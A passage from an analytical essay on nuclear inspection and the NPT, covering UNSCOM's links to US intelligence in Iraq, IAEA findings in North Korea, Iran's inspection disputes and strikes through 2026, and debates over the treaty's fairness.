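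Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence, and early in 1999 American newspapers reported two separate operations. In the first, which began as help for the inspectors, the United States installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of the security services that were hiding material from UNSCOM. According to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today, the Americans gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The same services guarded Saddam, and the newspapers claimed that the intercepts helped choose targets for the December bombing. The US government confirmed that it had installed the equipment, but argued that UNSCOM had asked for this help and that UN resolutions called for it.

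UNSCOM's leaders had no part in the second operation, according to Gellman (1999), a reporter at *The Washington Post*. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The technicians the United States lent to build the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave communications between Iraqi army commanders, which the inspectors had no use for.

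Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. The White House and State Department neither confirmed nor denied it. Gellman's sources told him that officials in Washington had considered the damage to arms control if the operation became public, but had decided that discovery was unlikely and the intelligence was worth the risk.

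Most of the risk the Americans took fell on UNSCOM, whose standing was already fragile. In March 1999 a UN panel reported that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, but it wanted monitoring to continue. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that UNMOVIC at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies.

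Iraq ended inspections before the newspaper reports came out, so the reports cannot have been the reason. But they made it much harder for other governments to dismiss Iraq's complaints as propaganda.

### The return in 2002

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after President George W. Bush had threatened war and the UN Security Council had passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported in the *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that over the next 16 weeks the agency's teams carried out 237 inspections at some 148 places, mostly unannounced, and examined more than 1,600 buildings. They also measured radiation along 8,000 km of road and sampled the main rivers. Iraq opened every place they asked to see without delay, including presidential compounds and private homes. It also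 let them question its scientists, though few agreed to speak entirely alone.

The United States claimed that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and inspectors found no evidence of any other purpose. The United States also claimed that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents behind this claim were forgeries.

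On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but he did not claim to have finished. In January, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), he had said the agency could give credible assurance "within the next few months" if Iraq actively cooperated. The agency did not get that time, as the inspectors suspended their work on 17 March and the American-led invasion began three days later.

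The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, confirmed that the inspectors had been right about what Iraq had. Its final report, issued in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. But the group also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, so the Americans had some reason to worry about what Iraq would do if the pressure stopped. Permanent monitoring was designed to address that worry, and the IAEA had sent the Council its work programme on 20 March, the day of the invasion.

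### How dust contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, producing about 90 g from damaged fuel rods. The samples inspectors took at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, did not fit this account.

Plutonium carries a kind of clock. A reprocessing plant removes americium from the plutonium, and new americium-241 then builds up as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If t is the number of years since separation, then

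americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

Dust from plutonium separated a year before the measurement has a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 0.05, which rises to about 0.16 after three years. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the dust should have given about the same date. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over a few years. The plutonium isotopes in the liquid waste should also have matched those in the plutonium that North Korea showed the inspectors, but they did not.

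The samples showed that undeclared plutonium should exist, but the IAEA said it could not tell whether there were grams or kilograms of it. To find out, it needed to measure more waste. American satellite photographs showed two buildings at Yongbyon that probably held such waste, one of which North Korea had tried to disguise. North Korea would not let inspectors take samples there.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites, and it later offered to protect any military secrets there. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which on 11 May only called on North Korea to comply. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June, but North Korea suspended it the day before, after talks with the United States, as WISE, an anti-nuclear information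 service, reported at the time. From then on North Korea claimed a special status that let it decide how much inspection to allow.

In May 1994 North Korea quickly emptied its Yongbyon reactor, in a way that made it impossible to measure fuel rods from known positions in the core. This destroyed what might have been the best remaining evidence of whether the reactor, which had been running since 1986, still held its first load of fuel. Inspectors wanted to know because North Korea could not have taken much plutonium from the reactor if the original fuel was still there, but if workers had secretly replaced it, the old load could have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

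### From the freeze to the bomb

Washington considered bombing Yongbyon and asked for UN sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in June 1994, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, it would receive modern reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, built by an international consortium, and fuel oil in the meantime.

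IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and monitored the freeze for eight years, but the deal did not require North Korea to account for the missing plutonium until just before the main parts of the new reactors arrived. The agency estimated in 2000 that resolving the question would take three to four years. North Korea refused even to discuss it, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The consortium was supposed to finish the first reactor in 2003 but did not start pouring concrete until August 2002.

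In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium stopped its oil shipments. North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 it left the NPT, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

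The Board sent the case back to the Security Council in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern". North Korea was free to take plutonium from the fuel that inspectors had been guarding since 1994, and it carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, three years and nine months after the withdrawal. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal and confirmed that five plants had shut down, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

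### Access, rewards and the price of leaving

Both countries lied to inspectors, but the Security Council could compel only Iraq. Iraq had lost a war, its neighbours hosted American aircraft, and it had accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire. In North Korea the IAEA had only its ordinary powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that sanctions and military action are matters for the Council. China had a veto on the Council and opposed sanctions in 1993 and 1994. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul, so an attack on Yongbyon could have started a war that killed a great many South Koreans.

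North Korea gained more by resisting inspectors than Iraq did by disarming. Iraq destroyed its weapons but got little sanctions relief, partly because it had lied about them so often. North Korea blocked an inspection and threatened to leave the treaty, then got a deal that gave it oil and promised it two reactors. It made no new plutonium at Yongbyon while the resulting freeze lasted, though critics understandably called the deal a reward for cheating. The deal's main weakness was that the used fuel stayed in the country, so the inspectors' work could be undone in a few weeks.

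North Korea faced few consequences at first for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its fuel oil shipments had already stopped and the Security Council took no action until the country tested a bomb. Iraq was bombed and kept under sanctions for shutting out inspectors, and the resulting uncertainty about its weapons was later used to justify an invasion. Other governments almost certainly noticed that the United States invaded Iraq, which had disarmed, and negotiated with North Korea, which was building a bomb. But North Korea's artillery had deterred an attack before it had a tested nuclear weapon, and few other countries have a rival's capital within artillery range.

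### Can inspectors use secrets safely?

Inspectors would have made much less progress in North Korea without American satellite pictures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists North Korea, Syria and Iran as countries where the IAEA learned of undeclared sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Governments hesitate to share such information because it can reveal how they got it.

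*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) addresses this as its central problem. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international agency can help by analysing and acting on secret evidence without circulating it widely. Using new data on what states gave the IAEA, they find that governments shared more intelligence after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, since the IAEA gained other powers during the same years. They accept that the arrangement reduces transparency and gives well-informed governments a subtle influence over the agency. A small country under suspicion may be unable to see the evidence against it.

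Publishing everything might not solve this. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. They find that enforcers who understand this choose which cases to reveal.

For inspections to work, intelligence has to flow only from governments to inspectors. The IAEA can use an American photograph to choose where to look in North Korea, and then check with its own samples. UNSCOM's relay stations carried information the other way, from Iraq to a government planning to bomb it. Independent checking also protects against bad intelligence, as the forged Niger documents showed. Acton (2014) describes inspectorates and intelligence agencies as complementary. Governments see inspectors as legitimate and let them in, which allows them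 to confirm or disprove what spies allege. An inspectorate that is used for spying loses that access, and so stops being useful to intelligence agencies.

### Do inspections fail without force?

Iraq provides the best evidence that threats of force make states comply with inspectors. Right after the Gulf War, Saddam ordered his centrifuge team back to work, but he dropped the plan when the Security Council threatened more force. Iraq also backed down under threat in the car-park standoff and the dispute over aircraft. In March 2003, ElBaradei suggested that Iraq's recent cooperation was possibly due to "ever-increasing pressure", in remarks quoted by PBS (2003). North Korea, which faced no comparable pressure, kept its two buildings closed to inspectors. However, Iraq's cooperation in 2002 is weaker evidence, because by then it had no nuclear programme to hide.

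The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 fits the opposing claim that force destroys consent. It did not bring Iraq back into compliance, and it left the Council with no inspectors on the ground. For the next four years the IAEA had to rely on satellite images and other outside sources, which ElBaradei called no substitute for inspections. But Iraq had never freely consented, and it had stopped cooperating before the bombing. The coercion of Iraq also did not frighten other countries away from inspection. Argentina, Brazil and Cuba all joined the NPT after 1991, and governments negotiated the Additional Protocol during the standoffs in Baghdad.

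The threats that worked were tied to a demand Iraq could meet, such as releasing an inspection team or letting an aircraft fly, and ended once Iraq complied. They stopped working when Saddam concluded that the Americans wanted him gone. North Korea's freeze worked the same way, but with rewards instead of threats, and it broke down once each side believed the other was not keeping its promises. Force can therefore make inspections work against a weak state for a time, as long as the state believes that giving in will end the danger. Force was never a realistic option against North Korea, so inspectors had no way to make it open two buildings, even though they could prove it had lied.

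## What has the Iran dispute shown since 2002?

Iran once accepted some of the most intrusive inspections any country has agreed to without first losing a war. Ten years later, it was keeping inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites, the United States and Israel had bombed several of them, and members of its parliament wanted to leave the NPT.

### Natanz and Arak

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Iran had been under a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974 but had not told inspectors about either plant.

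Building Natanz in secret was probably legal. Under the old rule, which still applied to Iran, it had to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The clear violations emerged in 2003, once inspectors began asking questions. Iran had imported nearly two tonnes of uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had used a little of it to test centrifuges at the electrical plant where inspectors found highly enriched dust. (The IAEA's later analysis mostly supported Iran's explanation that the dust came in on second-hand parts from Pakistan.)

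Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, but talks on a lasting deal failed, and Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran immediately stopped applying the protocol, so the referral left inspectors with less access.

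The Security Council did more about Iran than it later did about Syria. It told Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had barely begun enriching uranium in 2006, but by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Some were at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain that Iran disclosed in 2009 only days before Western leaders announced they had found it. The sanctions damaged Iran's economy badly enough to make it want a deal, but they did not stop enrichment.

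### What the 2015 deal added

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep only a small stock, and the others would lift most nuclear sanctions. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

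Some of the monitoring went further than the protocol. At Natanz the IAEA fitted instruments to the pipes that carried uranium gas. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector on the pipe can measure how much of it is there, while pressure and temperature sensors show how much uranium there is in total. The enrichment is proportional to

gamma count × temperature ÷ pressure.

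If an operator raised enrichment from 3.67 to 20 per cent at the same temperature and pressure, the count would rise more than fivefold. Inspectors would see the change without waiting weeks for a laboratory to analyse a sample.

Inspectors also monitored the workshops that made the main moving parts of centrifuges. If the agency knows how many centrifuges Iran has made and where each one is, Iran needs a secret workshop to equip a secret enrichment plant.

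The deal also put a deadline on disputes over access, which can drag on under the Additional Protocol. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request. After that, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

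Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. This objection is weak for work with uranium, because uranium dust is so hard to remove, but stronger for work that leaves no such traces, such as computer modelling of a warhead. As far as is publicly known, no dispute ever reached the commission, so the deadline was never tested.

Under the deal, permanent members of the Security Council also could not use their veto to stop UN sanctions from returning. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Baruch had wanted a similar limit on the veto in 1946, and Russia and China accepted one for one country, Iran.

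### How the deal came apart

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The IAEA had been confirming that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, reports in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, still cites 16 consecutive IAEA reports confirming this. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in stages.

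In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to reduce inspections unless sanctions ended. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule that it must submit designs as soon as it decides to build a plant. The IAEA says every other country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement follows that rule. The agency has not been inside Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

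The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, argues that the American exit excuses none of this, because Iran's duties under the NPT never depended on the deal. This is correct about the safeguards agreement but less convincing about the Additional Protocol, which Iran had never ratified and had resumed applying in exchange for sanctions relief that the United States then took away. Complying had not protected Iran from punishment, which is the problem Pauly describes in Iraq.

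### The finding of 12 June 2025

The latest finding came from a dispute older than the stockpile. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents out of Tehran. From 2019 the IAEA asked about several sites that Iran had never declared, and it found processed uranium in samples from some of them. The agency linked these sites mainly to a weapons effort that had ended in the early 2000s. Iran blamed sabotage and forged documents, but in 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had still not given a credible explanation.

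On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. Both the Reuters report *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published in The Straits Times, and the IAEA's own documents place the finding in that month. It came before the bombing, so Iran's later refusal to open the bombed sites cannot have caused it. The Arms Control Association gives that refusal as the cause and dates the finding to June 2026, when the Board passed another resolution.

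Israel attacked the next day, and its campaign lasted until 24 June. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* reports that, according to Iranian media, the attackers tried to justify the strikes with unfounded IAEA warnings about Iran's nuclear work. Israel had planned the operation long before the vote, but the finding gave it a useful argument. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that week that he had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

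The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo on 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, which returned on 28 September. Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are in force again.

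Inspectors returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not hit, Grossi reported in an IAEA statement (2025). On 20 November the Board asked him for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

### The missing uranium

By the IAEA's estimate, when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest from operating records. The usual claim that this is enough for ten bombs rests on a short calculation:

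440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235
265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Another 184 kg, enriched up to 20 per cent, held about one and a half more.

By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, or 90 per cent. If an operator enriched it to that level and discarded the leftovers at 20 per cent, about 49 kg of the 60 per cent material would yield one significant quantity. If each centrifuge does 5 units of separative work a year, a fair guess for Iran's newer machines, 170 of them could finish in about four weeks, and they would fit in a workshop. The operator would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon around it.

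A plant that small is easy to hide, so the uranium's location matters a great deal. The agency aims to check unused highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 its inspectors had not seen Iran's for almost eighteen months. They have lost what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each container is, and they cannot restore it simply by going back.

If Iran opened every tunnel and inspectors weighed only 300 kg of uranium, the missing 141 kg would hold about 85 kg of uranium-235, or more than three significant quantities. Iran might say that the bombs had burst the cylinders. That could be true, since uranium gas reacts with damp air to form a solid, which would be spread through tonnes of rubble. Inspectors could sample the rubble, but they could not measure the uranium in it nearly as accurately as in a sealed cylinder. Somebody might also have driven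 a few cylinders away, as each is only about the size of a diver's air tank. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite pictures of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of this uranium.

Inspectors also cannot count the centrifuges that workshops have been making unseen since 2021, so even a complete account of the uranium would leave them unsure whether Iran had secret enrichment plants. Just before the June 2025 war, Iran declared another enrichment plant, near Isfahan. The IAEA cancelled its planned first visit because of the attacks. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, and it cannot check Iran's later statement that the plant was attacked too.

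Inspectors rebuilt such a record in South Africa, but they had the plant's operating logs and a government that no longer needed secrecy. The bombing in Iran may have destroyed some of the logs there. Recovering the buried uranium would take weeks or months with special machinery, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*.

### War and referral

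Grossi advised on indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March the strikes damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, and satellite pictures showed severe damage at the heavy-water plant. Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr nuclear power site, where the IAEA saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. In May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates. In a statement from the IAEA (2026), Grossi called an attack on any such facility "taboo".

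In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Iran says the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks three weeks after signing it.

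On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In 2005 and 2006 the Board took about four months to go from finding non-compliance to referring Iran, but this time it took fifteen. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes the delay as giving Iran repeated chances to cooperate. It mentions the Board's duty to report non-compliance but not the bombing.

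Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, but the Chinese and Russian vetoes made the referral largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In 2025 the Council had already used its one-time procedure for bypassing the veto.

In his report for the November Board meeting, Grossi proposed that Iran start with "incremental steps" (as described by Arab News). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

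### Is a bombed country still bound?

Western governments hold that Iran may not suspend safeguards on its own authority, whatever has happened to its plants. The text of the safeguards agreement supports them. The agreement stays in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and it has no clause for wartime. Article 68 also requires a special report "without delay" when a state has reason to think it may have lost nuclear material, and Iran could write that report without letting inspectors in.

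Najafi (2026) presents Iran's legal case in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He says that safe access to the bombed plants is "materially impossible" and relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Iran has not ratified the convention, but courts generally treat both articles as customary law.

Article 61 lets a state suspend a treaty while an object indispensable for carrying it out is temporarily missing, and withdraw if the object is permanently gone. A collapsed enrichment hall might qualify, but only for inspections of that hall. The uranium doesn't qualify if it still exists, and if it is gone, Iran has to report that.

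Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. Iran can reasonably argue that no government would have accepted inspectors if it had expected inspected plants to be bombed. But its obligations are still to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors, even if doing so has become more dangerous. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a change-of-circumstances argument in a dispute over a dam on the Danube, and said that such a change could end a treaty only in exceptional cases.

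Najafi also says that Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which seems to conflict with the law of 2 July 2025. In November he said that Iran had a right to suspend them but had not used it. A state relying on these articles must normally give the other party formal notice, so Iran is claiming the benefit of a suspension it has not declared.

The American and Israeli attacks on Iran are themselves legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Council authorised neither campaign, and a breach of a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack that would justify self-defence. The IAEA's General Conference has also declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear plants violate international law, though its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. Even if the attacks were unlawful, they do not cancel Iran's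 safeguards agreement, because Iran made it with the IAEA, which took no part in them.

Iran therefore has a stronger case for delaying visits than for withholding information. The IAEA withdrew its own inspectors "for safety reasons", so it can hardly claim that danger never justifies a pause. But in 2026 the agency has not seen Iran's unbombed research reactor and laboratories either, apart from anything satellites could show. Iran did admit inspectors to Bushehr at the beginning of June, five weeks after the last attack it had reported there. Bushehr burns Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent and has little to do with the dispute. Iran's decisions about which sites to open seem to depend at least partly on what inspectors would find.

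### Could inspections guide the next strike?

Iran's other objection is that inspections could give its enemies intelligence. Najafi asked in November whether information from inspections could help the United States attack again. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the request to visit damaged plants was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites*. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, as Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports. Nobody has published evidence for that accusation.

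Inspections could help an attacker even if nobody leaked. Inspectors returning to Isfahan would record how much uranium had survived and in which tunnel, then seal it in place. A military planner would want those facts, and the United States sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports. This is the most severe form of the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran can cite a real precedent in UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq.

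Inspections probably mattered less to the 2025 strikes than Iran implies. Foreign intelligence services had found Natanz and Fordow on their own, and the locations had been public for years. The agency did publish how much enriched uranium Iran had and which plants were producing it. That information could reassure or alarm an opponent, and by 2025 it was alarming because of the enrichment Iran had chosen to do.

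Inspectors were visiting Iran's enrichment plants until the bombs fell, which makes it hard to accept The Jewish Press's claim that openness is "the surest protection against attack". Secrecy has not protected Iran either. An opponent that does not know where the uranium is has reason to suspect every tunnel, and the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, after eight months in which no inspector had entered the bombed plants.

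Western governments have not said how they would keep inspectors' findings from their own targeting staff, or promised not to bomb a site that Iran opens. Iran has not explained why a condemnation from the IAEA would make its plants safer. The uranium could be moved out of range. According to Zee News, Iran was considering a Russian offer to take custody of the 60 per cent material, and inspectors could then weigh it in Russia without visiting a bombed site. Araghchi has since said that giving up the uranium is a red line.

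### The threat to leave

On 20 September Iranian lawmakers sent parliament's presiding board a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider withdrawal. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reported the call and added that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said members would pass a bill urgently once the state had decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

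The bills are partly a bargaining tool, and Iran has made similar threats before without carrying them out. Inspectors already see little beyond Bushehr, so if Iran left the treaty, other governments would lose less information than they would have in 2015. But they would lose their legal claim to inspections, because Iran's safeguards agreement would end with its membership. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

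Leaving the NPT would also have drawbacks for Iran. The treaty forbids Russia to supply fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, so Iran would need a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA to keep Bushehr running on Russian fuel. The United States and Israel would probably also read the required three months' notice as a countdown. By the start of December 2026, Iran had not given notice.

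## Is the nuclear bargain fair, and why has it lasted?

Other governments can easily dismiss Iran's lawmakers when they denounce the NPT, because inspectors are waiting for answers about Iran's uranium. But countries with no known weapons programme have complained about the treaty since before it took effect, and some of them still restrict what inspectors may see.

### What exactly is unequal?

The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and bars every other member from having them.

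| | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None | May keep them while negotiating disarmament |
| Inspection | All peaceful nuclear material, as a duty | Only what each state offers |
| Who checks the main promise | The IAEA | Nobody |
| Who responds to a breach | The Board, then the Security Council | The Security Council, where each of the five has a veto |

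The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), adds two grievances to those in the table. Protection is unequal even among states without nuclear weapons, because NATO members have American nuclear guarantees and most of Africa and Latin America have no such ally. The right to peaceful technology in Article IV is also shrinking. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised in a trade agreement with Washington never to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and many American experts want other newcomers to nuclear power to promise the same, though nobody asks Germany, the Netherlands or Japan to stop enriching uranium.

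The inspection gap is probably the least serious of these complaints, because the five recognised nuclear powers have no forbidden bomb programme to hide and the gap mainly hurts firms whose competitors are not inspected.

Article VI, the promise to negotiate disarmament, matters far more. It sets no deadline, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to a little over 12,000, which defenders of the five can cite as progress. Most of that reduction came from American and Russian decisions around the end of the Cold War, and it has largely ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the two countries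 have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. He concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Kimball runs an American group that campaigns for arms control, but it is hard to see how the five can be meeting a duty to negotiate when they are not negotiating.

States that gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise have reason to ask whether that promise is being kept. Some people think complaints about the bargain's fairness are misplaced. In New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, Christopher Ford, who later ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, remarks that other technologies have also spread from a few owners to many without much talk of fairness. That is true, but the latecomers to gunpowder or steam engines had not signed a treaty promising never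 to acquire them.

A fairer treaty may not have been available in 1968, since the United States and the Soviet Union would not have signed one that disarmed them. Equal terms have been possible for chemical weapons, but few generals thought those worth having by 1993, when the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed. The convention applies the same ban and the same inspections to every member, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

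### India's "nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the NPT, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

He argued that if nuclear weapons keep the peace between the United States and Russia, they should do the same for India, which had fought wars with both China and Pakistan. But if they are too dangerous for India to own, he reasoned, the five should not have them either. India, he wrote, would accept either universal disarmament or "equal security for the entire world", but not a permanent rule that allowed its rival China the bomb and denied it to India. He also complained that China, a member of the treaty, had helped Pakistan's weapons programme without being penalised.

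Singh's argument about fairness is hard to answer. The usual reply is that every additional nuclear power makes war or an accident more likely. With five nuclear-armed states there are 10 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, with nine there are 36, and with twenty there would be 190. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but the danger still grows faster than the number of nuclear-armed states. This gives everyone a reason to stop India from becoming a nuclear power, but the same reason applies to disarming the five, which is Singh's point.

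Singh's historical claims are weaker than his logic. He says that the decision in 1995 to make the treaty permanent left India with no choice but to build weapons openly. In the same article he calls the 1998 tests a continuation of policies going back almost to independence, and India had first tested a device in 1974. It made the plutonium for that test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Singh says this broke no agreement, but Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes a dual strategy of building weapons while criticising the treaty as discriminatory and proposing disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a consensus that India needed the weapons for its security and to a public wish for international recognition. Singh also names Africa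 as a region left without nuclear protection. African governments had responded to that in 1996 by signing a treaty that made their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

### The exemption of 2008

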